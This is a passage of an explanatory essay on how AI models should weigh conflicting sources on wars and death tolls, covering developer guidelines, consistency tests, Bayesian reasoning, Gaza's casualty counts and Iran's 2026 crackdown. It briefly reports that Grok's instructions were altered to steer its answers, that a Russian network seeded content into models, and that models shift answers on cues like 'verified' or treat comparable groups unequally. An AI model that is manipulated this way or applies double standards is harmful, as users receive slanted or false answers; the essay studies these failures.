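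Firmer evidence comes from May 2025, when Grok began bringing up South Africa's racial politics in unrelated conversations. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's response software that had steered it towards a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised. One person with access to Grok's instructions could affect all its conversations at once, without the millions of articles that Russia's network needed to influence some answers to obscure questions.

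Developers have their own stakes even when nobody pressures them. Google and xAI supply the models for America.gov and presumably want to keep the American government as a customer. A company that is suing a government, or defending itself against one, may prefer answers that make that government look bad. Someone asking about a government that has a contract or lawsuit with a model's developer could put the same question to a model from a company that has neither. If the answers differ, the developer's stake is one possible reason. Matching answers could still be wrong, because both models may have learned the same claim from the same press release.

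## What rule should a model follow, and how should it word the answer?

A model that has found State A's denial, State B's death toll and the NGO's accusation still has to turn them into an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published guidance on how their models should behave, but it covers honesty and fairness in general terms and leaves most of this problem to the model.

### What developers ask for

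OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The edition from a year earlier listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The question "Why did State A bomb the market?" contains an accusation, and a model should notice it before answering.

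An older edition, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, dealt more directly with disputes. It described the core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Two careful people could follow that instruction and write different answers about the strike. One might give State A's denial a full paragraph because a government's position is significant, while the other might give it half a sentence because a government with so much to lose isn't a reliable source on this question.

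In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October revision with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases (the market strike is one).

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. It wants Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and to use neutral terms. But it rules out false balance and wants Claude to state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't welcome it.

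xAI has published instructions for Grok that deal with sources more specifically. In July 2025 it told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when analysing current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. That is a blanket discount for one type of source, and it gives Grok no help in choosing between a ministry and an NGO.

None of this guidance settles whether an official denial is enough to make a fact contested, or how sure a model must be before it drops the words "according to".

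### Five candidate rules

A developer could give the model a fixed ranking of source types, or tell it to judge arguments and ignore who makes them. The developer could also have the model weigh each source case by case, attribute every disputed claim without taking a side, or wait for courts and international bodies to rule.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the market strike at two points in time. On the first day, the NGO blames State A without publishing any evidence, and State A denies responsibility. A year later, the NGO has published satellite images of the launch and fragments with serial numbers from State A's stocks, and outside specialists have checked both. State A still denies responsibility, and no court has ruled.

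| Rule | Answer on the first day | Answer a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Rank governments above NGOs | State A did not fire the missile | State A did not fire the missile |
| Judge the argument and ignore the speaker | Nobody has given any evidence | State A fired the missile |
| Weigh access, stake, record and cost | Uncertain, depending mainly on the NGO's record | State A fired the missile |
| Attribute every disputed claim | The NGO blames State A, which denies it | The NGO blames State A, which denies it |
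| Defer to courts and international bodies | There is no ruling | There is no ruling |

Three of the five rules give the same answer on both dates, although the evidence has changed completely.

A fixed ranking of sources is quick and predictable, and anyone can inspect it. It works for routine facts such as birth dates, but a government that records those honestly may still lie about a missile. Putting NGOs first would be no safer, because a government can set up its own NGO. When two governments contradict each other, the ranking doesn't show which one to believe.

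Ignoring the speaker protects unpopular sources from prejudice. Nazi Germany was right about who had killed the Polish officers at Katyn, and a reader who could have examined the graves would not have needed to trust it. Ignoring the speaker also makes a forged letterhead useless. But many claims rest on the speaker's word. In the earlier example, an accusation raised the probability that State A was responsible from 0.50 to 0.70 if it came from the NGO that accuses readily, and to 0.94 if it came from the cautious one. A model that ignored the name, and treated each NGO as equally likely to be the accuser, would arrive at 0.80 both times, which is too high for the first NGO and too low for the second.

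Weighing access, stake, record and cost comes closest of the five to what Bayes' rule requires, because it uses everything the model knows about a source. It also gives the model a lot of discretion, which can hide prejudice. There is evidence that models use such discretion badly. In the experiments described earlier, many models changed their answers when a table appeared twice or when someone wrote "verified" beside a claim. A developer can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by having the model state which facts about a source it relied on.

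A model that only attributes claims will rarely write anything false, and its developer will have fewer quarrels with governments. Wikipedia editors also use attribution when reliable sources conflict. But if a model does this in every dispute, any party can make a fact look disputed by issuing a single press release. Attribution also helps only readers who know the source, and few would recognise the Hanover Institute.

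Courts hear both sides, test the evidence and publish their reasons. Deferring to them works best for legal questions, such as whether a killing was a war crime, because deciding those questions is part of a court's job. But a ruling may take years, or never come because no court has jurisdiction. If a model waited for a ruling before answering, it could not tell an aid official anything about a strike that happened last week.

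The rules fail in different cases, so a model can use each for the part of a claim it suits. It can check measurements regardless of who published them, and weigh the source when a claim rests on testimony. For a legal label, it should report what a court or inquiry found and under which standard of proof. If real doubt remains after weighing, it should say who makes the claim without giving a verdict. It can safely rely on the ranking of sources only for routine facts that nobody gains by misreporting.

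### Loi's epistemic constitution

Loi argues that developers should write down norms for how models form and express beliefs, and calls such a document an epistemic constitution. Current models seem to lack a settled norm about sources. Claude Sonnet 4 ended one of Loi's test conversations by saying that an argument's strength does not depend on who makes it. It ended another, in which its ratings had varied by 0.40 depending on the source, by stressing the importance of considering the source.

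Loi describes two kinds of constitution. A Platonic constitution assumes that designers know what correct reasoning looks like. It requires the model to judge logic and evidence and, by default, to ignore the source. A Liberal constitution, in a sense unrelated to party politics, makes no such assumption. It sets procedures that keep shared inquiry working and allows the model to consider sources for reasons it can state.

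Loi tests each norm with an idea adapted from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon: a model should follow a policy that other people could not reasonably reject if they also wanted inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting. The stallholder who saw the missile could reasonably reject a rule that governments always outrank individuals, because her testimony could never count against a ministry. Loi derives eight principles this way, and the table applies them to the market strike.

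| Principle | What a model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make its reasons and its judgments about sources open to inspection | Explain that State A's denial counted for little because it was predictable |
| Costly signal crediting | Give extra weight to a statement whose real cost is a reason to trust it | Credit a genuine admission by State A |
| Challenge-responsiveness | Answer objections with reasons | Go through the crater analysis with a user who doubts it |
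| Revisability | Change its view for good reasons, but not under pressure alone | Reconsider when radar data appear, but not because the user is angry |
| Calibration | Express as much confidence as the evidence supports | Write "probably" when the probability is about 0.80 |
| Provenance | Show where each claim comes from | Separate what a search found from what the model inferred |
| Representation fairness | Describe each side's position without distorting it | Report State A's actual explanation as well as the fact that it denies firing |
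| Gaming resistance | Keep its judgment stable when only the framing changes | Treat "Did State A do it?" and "Why did State A do it?" alike |

A model can't fully satisfy some of these. For example, it often can't trace a fact it learned in training to its source. Loi also warns that the reasons a model gives are not a verified account of the computation behind its answer.

Loi adds four things for a model to consider when it judges testimony: what the source would be expected to say, what it would lose by saying something else, whether anyone can check the claim directly, and what the source could have known.

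The most practical advice is to keep three judgments apart. A model should separately assess how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and how likely it is that the source really made the statement. Imagine that a document appears online in which State A's defence ministry admits the strike. In the earlier example, a genuine admission had a likelihood ratio of 50, because State A would admit the strike with probability 0.1 if responsible and 0.002 if not. Now allow a probability of 0.05 that someone would circulate a forgery whenever there was no real admission:

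*likelihood ratio = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.05) = 0.145 ÷ 0.0519 ≈ 2.8*

The document then raises the probability that State A was responsible from 0.50 to only 0.74. If the model finds the same text on the ministry's own website, the ratio rises back towards 50. A model that merged everything into one score might mark the document down as "out of character" and never check the ministry's website. It might also mark down a sound trajectory calculation in the document's appendix, even though the calculation would be just as sound if a forger wrote it.

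### Can anyone write the weights down in advance?

A more sophisticated Platonic constitution could include detailed rules about sources, such as giving fixed extra weight to every statement against interest. Loi replies that nobody can specify the correct weights in advance. How much a statement harms the speaker's interests depends on who makes it and where, so a fixed weight would ignore real differences, and a list of all the differences would never end.

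This is right about the numbers but goes too far about the method. Bayes' rule fixes in advance how a likelihood ratio should change the odds. Nobody can fix the ratio itself in advance, because it varies by source. It is high for an admission by a government that almost never confesses and low for one by a militia that likes to boast. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights lists the factors it will consider when assessing a country report but doesn't assign points to them.

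A developer can also write some firm rules without knowing anything about the case. The model should not count a copy of a report as a second source, treat "not proved" as "false", or give any weight to the word "verified" if anyone can add it. These rules are easy to test, unlike an instruction to weigh stakes appropriately.

Loi's argument has a larger gap, because it shows that fixed weights will sometimes be wrong but not that a model's own judgment will be wrong less often. If a crude rule gets 80 disputes in 100 right, and a model that weighs each case gets 75, the developer should use the crude rule until the model improves, even if a skilled person could get 90. Loi makes no such comparison and leaves it to future work to turn the principles into standards that auditors can apply.

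OpenAI also leaves room for judgment. It compares its Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs something like case law to interpret it. But it argues that specific guidance makes a model more predictable, especially when the model knows little about the user's situation. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same norms and reach different judgments, as two historians might. Predictability still matters, because it is harder to accept one model telling one user that State A fired the missile and telling another user, on the same evidence, that nobody knows.

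One reasonable approach is to set the questions and prohibitions in advance, let the model decide how much weight to give each source, and then test whether it treats governments and advocates alike.

### Swapping the names

The simplest such test is to swap the parties. The tester rewrites the question so that State B's missile hits a market in State A, swaps every other detail to match, and compares the two answers. The model has applied different standards if it requires a list of names from one ministry but accepts the other's total, or if it writes that one government "says" and the other "claims". The tester should repeat each version several times, because a model's wording also varies by chance.

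Swapping one real country for another can change the evidence as well as the name. There may be good reasons for a model to treat Russian and Dutch statements differently, given how each country has behaved since the downing of flight MH17. Invented countries avoid this problem, but tests that use them will miss any prejudice the model has about Russia. A tester should use both, and read the model's reasons when the results differ.

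In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a large version of this test for American politics. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They made 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism, and gave models the same request about both topics in each pair. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack each of two religions, it gave a strong critique of Christianity but refused to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead.

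Another model graded the answers on two measures, where higher scores are better. For "sentiment consistency", it checked both answers in a pair for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as extra caveats for one side. For "helpfulness consistency", it graded how directly and fully each answer dealt with the request.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
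| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, a small open model | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The two measures detect opposite failures. A model that hedges every answer looks balanced but helps nobody, so it scores well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency. A model that writes whatever each user wants gets the opposite scores. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

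To train the small model, they rewarded answers to one set of prompts roughly like this:

*reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness*

Because the two scores are multiplied rather than added, a perfectly balanced refusal earns nothing. The training used only about 1,000 prompts. The trained model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on a separate test of even-handedness built by Anthropic researchers.

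"Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name, because the measure is an average over single answers. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100%, a model that helps one side fully and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. GPT-5.5 graded the reported results, including its own, although the ranking of models stayed the same with other graders. The topics are American or Western, so the percentages don't measure how a model would treat two governments at war.

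Neither measure checks whether an answer is true, which matters more for a question about the market strike than for one about socialism and capitalism. The training gave its highest balance score to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. Phan and colleagues intend this for contested framing and say their method leaves consensus positions unchanged. But no midpoint between "State A fired the missile" and "State A did not" is true. A developer who trained a model to answer halfway between two governments' accounts would reward the government whose account was furthest from the facts.

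Equal treatment means applying the same standards to each side, even if the results are very different. If State B's casualty lists have matched later burial records in 18 of 20 disputes, and State A's in 10, a fair model will give more weight to State B's next list. It passes the swap test if exchanging the two records would lead it to give more weight to State A's list instead.

### False balance and premature certainty

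False balance means presenting two accounts as equally well supported when they aren't. A model would do this if it wrote only that experts and the CDC disagree about vaccines and autism, because that implies the evidence is evenly divided. The opposite error, premature certainty, is stating a claim as fact before the evidence justifies it. Anyone who repeated the Kuwaiti incubator story without attribution in December 1990 made that mistake.

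A model that tries harder to avoid one of these errors will commit the other more often, so somebody has to decide how bad each one is. Suppose a developer thinks that stating a false accusation as fact is ten times as harmful as hedging a true one. If *p* is the probability that State A fired the missile, the expected harms are:

*harm from stating it as fact = (1 − p) × 10*

*harm from hedging = p × 1*

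Stating the accusation as fact does less harm when *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. If a false accusation is 50 times as harmful rather than 10, perhaps because it could help start a war, the threshold rises to 0.98. The cautious NGO's accusation, at 0.94, passes the first threshold but not the second. If two such NGOs investigated separately and made the same accusation, the probability would rise to 0.996, which passes both.

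The choice between 10 and 50 is a value judgment that evidence about the missile can't settle. But whatever ratio the developer chooses, the model should use it for both states. A model that required a probability of 0.98 before accusing State A but only 0.91 before accusing State B would fail the swap test, even if every statement it made was accurate. Because the probabilities are rough guesses, a model that comes out just above the threshold should still hedge.

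### Three answers about the market strike

The wording should change as evidence arrives. The three answers below are for the same user, who wants to know who fired the missile and how many people died.

On the first day, the evidence is thin. The NGO has telephoned survivors, and nobody has published any physical evidence.

> It isn't clear yet who fired the missile. A human rights group working in the region blames State A, based on telephone interviews with survivors. State A denies it. I found no radar tracks, satellite images or photographs of fragments that would show where the missile came from. State B's health ministry says 43 people died. It receives hospital and morgue records but hasn't published a list of names. Both governments are parties to the conflict and have a stake in the answer.

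The answer attributes every disputed claim, because none has enough support to be stated as fact. It also tells the user how the NGO and the ministry could know what they say, which "each side blames the other" would leave out. It mentions both governments' stakes in the same sentence so that neither looks like the only one with a motive.

Three weeks later, the evidence is mixed. The NGO has published photographs of the crater, but State A has pointed to an air-defence missile that State B launched at about the same time.

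> State A probably fired the missile, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The crater's shape suggests that the missile came from State A's side of the border, and two weapons specialists with no ties to the human rights group that photographed the crater agree. State A says that one of State B's air-defence missiles fell on the market. State B did launch one at about that time and hasn't let outsiders see where it landed. At least 36 people died. State B has published 43 names, and reporters have confirmed 36 of them, including five soldiers.

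Suppose the crater evidence is six times as likely if State A fired the missile as if it didn't, and the air-defence launch is two-thirds as likely. Even odds then become 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80, which is high enough for "probably" but below both thresholds. The answer gives State A more space than it did on the first day because State A has now made a checkable claim that was partly true. If the model gave every denial the same half-sentence, the user wouldn't learn this.

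The death toll no longer depends on the ministry alone, so the model can state "at least 36" as fact and attribute the other seven names to State B. It gives the number of soldiers because the user might otherwise assume that all the dead were civilians.

After a year, the evidence is strong. State B's stray missile has turned up elsewhere, and records from outside both countries identify the missile that hit the market.

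> State A fired the missile. Serial numbers on the fragments match missiles that the manufacturer sold to State A, and a third country's radar tracked the missile across the border. State A still denies responsibility but hasn't explained either finding. The air-defence missile it blamed landed in a field 12 kilometres away. The strike killed at least 43 people, including seven soldiers. No court has ruled on whether the strike was a war crime. That depends partly on the intended target and on what the commander knew about the people in the market.

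The first sentence now has no attribution, because "investigators say" would suggest a doubt that the evidence has removed. The denial stays in because the user may see it elsewhere and should know how it compares with the evidence. Phan and colleagues point out that reversing the two halves of a sentence can change the impression it leaves without changing the facts. For example, "The radar tracked the missile from State A, but State A denies firing it" ends on the doubt. The answer above instead presents the denial alongside the findings that State A has failed to explain.

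The serial numbers and radar tracks show only whose missile it was, so they don't settle whether the strike was a war crime. If a court later convicts the commander, the model can report the conviction and the standard of proof. If State A publishes launch records that contradict the radar, and outside specialists authenticate them, the model should go back to "probably", or a weaker word, and tell the user what changed.

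## How do these tests work on two disputed death tolls?

The market strike was an invented case, so its evidence could arrive in a convenient order, but the evidence on real death tolls is messier. In Gaza, a health ministry under Hamas has counted the dead in a war with Israel, and Israel has often rejected the ministry's figures. In Iran, the government and its critics abroad published very different tolls for the crackdown on protests in January 2026. A model can check the same things in both cases: what each source could know, what it stood to gain, how it counted, whether its earlier claims proved accurate, and whether anyone else counted separately.

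### How Gaza's health ministry counts

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007, so Gaza's health ministry belongs to one side in the war. Its staff are medical professionals, and other countries generally regard its detailed records as reliable, according to NPR's *Over 1,000 people killed during Gaza ceasefire, Palestinian authorities say* (2026).

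Epstein's *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War* describes how deaths reached the ministry's total. Hospitals and morgues report to a central database, as they did in earlier wars. Since January 2024, families have also been able to report deaths online. When fighting shut many hospitals in late 2023, the ministry began using a vague third category, "media reports". On 31 March 2024, this category accounted for 15,070 of the 32,845 deaths, or 46%.

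The ministry has reasons both to overstate and to understate the toll. A high toll brings Gaza sympathy and puts pressure on Israel. But Hamas also wants to hide its military losses, and Epstein reports that it presses families not to publicise the deaths of fighters.

Between October 2023 and March 2025 the ministry published eight lists of the dead, most with names, ages and ID numbers. Israel keeps its own copy of the Palestinian population registry, so if the ministry had invented victims, Israel could have looked them up and exposed it. The registry can't show that a real person has died, but living people wrongly listed as dead can object, and some did.

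### What the critics objected to

Israel argued that nobody could trust Gaza's health ministry because Hamas controlled it, and that the ministry's totals mixed fighters with civilians. In 2023 President Biden said he had "no confidence" in the figures, according to Middle East Eye's *New Airwars report finds Gaza health ministry death toll 'broadly reliable'*. The United Nations accepted them.

Epstein makes more specific criticisms. On 1 April 2024 the ministry added 2,864 deaths that families had reported and removed the same number from its "media reports" category, so the total rose only by that day's 71 new deaths. Epstein found the same kind of offset in nine periods and concluded that the category had hidden major revisions, whether or not the ministry intended this. Until October 2024 the ministry also added family reports without vetting them. Between August 2024 and March 2025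 it removed 3,668 names, some because the people were alive or in prison, or had died of natural causes.

These are serious faults, but the ministry corrected many of them. By December 2024 it had emptied the "media reports" category. Its March 2025 list had an entry for each of the 50,021 deaths it claimed, nearly all with full details. Epstein works for the Washington Institute, an American think tank broadly sympathetic to Israel, and had earlier written *How Hamas Manipulates Gaza Fatality Numbers*. His conclusion that the March list "largely reflects real deaths" therefore deserves more weight than the same statement from a Palestinian official.

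Hamas also runs the Government Media Office, which published its own breakdown of the dead although it had no authority or means to collect such data. The UN repeated the office's figures for months before stopping in May 2024. In March 2025 the office gave the same total as the ministry but listed about 4,900 fewer men and that many more women and children. A model that discounted both bodies equally for their ties to Hamas would treat the ministry's list of names and the office's unsupported breakdown as equally good evidence.

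### The al-Ahli explosion

The ministry's worst known figure is its death toll for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, which killed families sheltering in the grounds. The ministry blamed Israel and reported 500 deaths, then revised the toll to 471 the next day.

Human Rights Watch (2023) could not corroborate the ministry's count of 471 dead. The ministry had reported only 342 injured, which was unusually few for so many deaths, and the toll seemed out of proportion to the visible damage. The director of al-Shifa hospital, which received the victims, told reporters that about 250 had died. Landay reported for Reuters that American intelligence put the toll at the low end of 100 to 300. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 63 of the dead from public posts and testimony, but it regards this as a minimum.

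The United States is Israel's ally, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. The hospital director had no such reason, and worked in the health system that the ministry runs. The official toll was therefore probably too high, perhaps about twice the true number.

The ministry may also have blamed the wrong side. Human Rights Watch found that the crater, fireball and sound fitted a rocket of the kind Palestinian armed groups often fire, and that a large Israeli bomb was highly unlikely, but it could not establish who had launched the rocket. Gaza's police had collected the fragments, and a Hamas official promised to show them to the world. Another Hamas official later said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Hamas's failure to produce the fragments counts against its version. Israel's account also had errors. The New York Times found that a video Israel had cited did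 not show the projectile that hit the hospital. Airwars still lists the cause as contested.

The mistake hardly affects the overall toll. By 23 November the authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 deaths. If the al-Ahli explosion killed only 100 people, the other 371 reported deaths would be 2.5% of that total. The episode is better evidence about figures that the ministry announces within hours of a single strike than about the overall count. Israeli officials contested the tolls of particular incidents more often than the overall count, according to JTA's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war* (2026). A model should be especially careful with the tolls of single strikes, because an early ChatGPT model made its own errors about them.

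### Counting from overlapping lists

Airwars took the names in public reports from the first weeks of the war and found 75% of them on the ministry's list. This suggests that the ministry was recording real victims but missing some. The comparison can't show whether the ministry had also added invented people, because they would not appear in the public reports that Airwars started from.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used overlaps between lists to estimate how many deaths were on none of them. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. In its simplest form:

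*estimated total = names on list 1 × names on list 2 ÷ names on both*

Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a collection of obituaries has 300, and 200 names are on both. The hospital list includes two-thirds of the people in the obituaries. If it also includes two-thirds of everyone who died, the death toll is 900.

That works only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If families who reach a hospital are also more likely to post an obituary, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if obituaries mostly cover people who never reached a hospital. Jamaluddine and colleagues therefore used three lists, from hospitals, the ministry's online survey and obituaries on social media, and averaged several models of how the lists might depend on each other.

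The Lancet study estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, with a range from 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had counted 37,877, so by this estimate it had missed about 41% of the deaths. The Lancet's press release, which Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported* reproduces, wrongly called the estimate 41% higher than the official count, when it is 70% higher. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025) repeated the mistake. A model could catch the error by dividing the estimate by the official count.

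Two of the three lists came from the ministry, which is a weakness because the method could magnify any exaggeration in them. If 60 of the 600 names on the hospital list in the example were invented, they would lengthen the list without adding to the overlap. The estimate would still be 900, when the right answer was 810, so 60 invented names would add 90 deaths to the total. The economist Michael Spagat also warned that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested, according to the NZ Herald.

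### A household survey

Spagat then led a study that did not use the ministry's death records, *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). Interviewers from a Palestinian research centre in Ramallah visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They first asked who had lived in the household just before the war, then what had happened to each person. This order made it harder for respondents to include a dead cousin or neighbour from another household, whose death could then be counted more than once.

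The households had 9,729 members, of whom 393 had died violently, or about 4%. The sample had too many men and too many small households, so the researchers weighted each person so that the sample matched Gaza's prewar population. The weighted rate was 3.4%, which amounts to 75,200 violent deaths, with a range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, about 35% lower. Women, children and older people made up 56.2% of the dead in the survey and 54.0% in the ministry's data.

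The survey's weaknesses could make its estimate too high or too low. Nobody could report for families in which everyone had died, and the interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, though they did interview people who had fled those areas. Some respondents may have reported deaths that did not happen. One team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its interviews lowers the estimate to 64,100. The researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. The director of the centre that was paid to do the interviews also co-wrote the paper. But the main result, that the ministry's count was too low, held in all of these checks on the calculations.

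The survey also contradicts much higher claims by some of Israel's critics. In *Counting the dead in Gaza*, a letter to The Lancet, Khatib, McKee and Yusuf (2024) projected that there could be four indirect deaths, for instance from disease, for every violent one. Physicians who had worked in Gaza wrote to President Biden that 62,413 people had died of starvation. Spagat and colleagues estimated only 16,300 non-violent deaths from all causes by January 2025, which was 8,540 more than would have been expected without the war. The physicians had seen hospital conditions first-hand, but this did not give them a count for the whole territory. The survey doesn't cover later deaths from hunger, and conditions worsened after it, with international monitors declaring a famine in Gaza City in August 2025.

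### What Israel has accepted

In January 2026 several Israeli outlets reported that the military accepted a toll of about 70,000. *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* (Ayyub, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who told the news site Ynet that the estimate excluded missing people. JTA gave the official's figure as 71,000, while the ministry's count at the time was 71,667. The military then said publicly that the published details did "not reflect official" data.

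Israel had every reason to prefer a lower number, so the briefing is strong evidence that its officers no longer thought the ministry had greatly exaggerated. But the reports all came from one briefing, and Israel may not have made its own count. According to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*, the military was still analysing the ministry's data to work out who had been a fighter. If the 70,000 came from that data, the agreement shows that Israel, a hostile reader with access to the population registry, had found no large-scale invention in it, but it isn't a second measurement of the toll.

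By 5 December 2026 the Palestinian toll had reached 74,812, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*. WAFA is the official news agency of the Palestinian Authority, a rival of Hamas.

### What a better total leaves open

A more accurate total does not show how many of the dead were fighters. In January 2025 Israel's military chief said the military had killed nearly 20,000 militants, while American intelligence estimated 10,000 to 15,000. Israel's number would make fighters 41% of the ministry's 49,090 deaths, while the lowest American number would make them 13% of the survey's 75,200. These percentages are rough because each source may have counted deaths that the others missed.

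The age and sex of the dead give limited evidence of how many were fighters. Women, children and older people made up 56.2% of the survey's dead, and few of them can have been fighters, apart from some teenage boys, so fighters were probably a minority. This doesn't show how many of the remaining men were fighters. Epstein notes that men aged 18 to 45 were 2.84 times as likely to appear on the ministry's list as women of the same age, and he attributes the gap largely to fighters. But men often die at higher rates than women in wars for other reasons too.

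The total also can't show who caused each death. The ministry attributes every death to Israel, although Palestinian rockets sometimes fall inside Gaza. The total also doesn't settle whether Israel intended to destroy the Palestinians as a group, which is the legal question still before the International Court of Justice. If a user asks how many people have died, a model can therefore answer firmly without taking a position on genocide.

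The table gives the answers that the evidence supported at three dates.

| Date | What a careful model could have stated | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2023 | Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run administration, says about 14,800 people have died. The UN accepts its totals and Israel disputes them. The ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians. Its toll for al-Ahli hospital is probably too high. | The ministry had published names and ID numbers in October, but no outside estimate of the total existed. |
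| Mid-January 2025 | The ministry's count is probably too low. It recorded 37,877 violent deaths by June 2024, while a study that used some of its records estimates 55,000 to 79,000. | The comparison of names and the capture–recapture study both found missing deaths. |
| December 2026 | More than 70,000 people have died violently in Gaza. The ministry has counted 74,812, and the true number is probably higher. The share of fighters is disputed. | A household survey reached a higher figure without the ministry's death records, and Israeli officers reportedly accepted about 70,000. |

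By December 2026 the model can state "more than 70,000" without attribution. The survey's range started at 63,600 deaths by early January 2025, and the ministry has since added over 25,000 deaths to its count, although some of those may be earlier deaths that families reported late. The model should not assume that the ministry is still missing 35% of deaths, which would imply a toll of about 115,000, because late reports may have filled part of the gap.

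### Iran's crackdown

In late December 2025 Iranian shopkeepers began protesting about the economy, and the protests grew into a mass movement against the Islamic Republic. The largest rallies took place on 8 and 9 January 2026, when security forces responded with a deadly crackdown. The authorities had shut down the internet, so outsiders received little information.

On 21 January state television gave the first official death toll, 3,117. The figure came from the interior ministry and a state foundation for the families of people killed in wars, as De Ruiter (2026) reported in *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters*. The foundation relied on a forensic body affiliated with the judiciary, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). Middle East Eye reported that the foundation described 2,427 of the dead as "martyrs", meaning members of the security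 forces or innocent bystanders, and the rest as protesters.

Two groups abroad had already published higher figures. On 14 January, Iran Human Rights, based in Oslo, reported at least 3,428 protesters killed. *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (Iran Human Rights, 2026) attributes most of that count to sources inside Iran's health ministry, where staff had registered 3,379 protester deaths in five days. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), based in the United States, had counted 4,519 deaths by 21 January, according to ICTJ's *At Least 3,117 People Killed During Iran Protests, State Media Reports* (2026). The European Conservative's *Human Rights Group* gives HRANA's breakdown from five days later.

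| Source and date | Total | Protesters | Security forces and bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | 690 | 2,427 |
| Iran Human Rights, 14 January | At least 3,428 | At least 3,428 | Not in this figure |
| HRANA, 26 January | 5,848 | 5,520, plus 77 minors | 251 |

HRANA's total was less than twice the government's, but it counted eight times as many dead protesters and about a tenth as many dead bystanders and members of the security forces. The categories may not match exactly, since the government could have classed someone as a bystander whom HRANA classed as a protester. Even so, a model that reported only the totals would leave out most of the disagreement.

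The next day HRANA said it had confirmed over 6,000 deaths and was investigating more than 17,000 others, according to AFP's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6000* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *Iranian State Media Claims 3,117 Killed in Protests* attributed a much higher toll, more than 20,000, to rights groups. HRANA's confirmed and open cases also add up to more than 20,000, but that sum is a death toll only if every case under investigation is a real and separate death.

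The Iranian government had by far the best access to the facts, because it ran the forensic service and could compel hospitals to hand over their records. It also had the strongest reasons to understate how many protesters its forces had killed. Its record gives little reassurance. In January 2020, its officials denied for three days that Iranian forces had shot down a Ukrainian airliner, then admitted it.

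The official total is still useful, because a government embarrassed by the killings conceded more than 3,000 deaths. The breakdown deserves much less trust, because the authorities blamed "terrorists" for the violence and a large number of dead officers and bystanders supports that account. A model can treat "more than 3,000 people died" as common ground and attribute the figure of 2,427 "martyrs" to the government.

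HRANA opposes the government's abuses and gains attention from a high count. It also had to rely on informants during an internet shutdown. But it kept confirmed deaths apart from cases under investigation and included 209 members of the security forces in its toll. A group that only wanted to report as many victims as possible would have had little reason to do either. The rise from 4,519 to over 6,000 in six days also fits a slow case-by-case count, though it doesn't show that each case was sound.

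Iran Human Rights and HRANA may have relied on some of the same informants, so their figures may not be independent. The alleged records from inside the health ministry would be stronger support, because officials made them for their own use and they contradict the government's public figure. But outsiders have only the group's account of what its sources said. The Associated Press had not verified the official toll or HRANA's when it reported them, according to PTI's *Iran Officially Reports 3,117 Dead In Recent Protests* (2026).

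A model answering from these reports could write:

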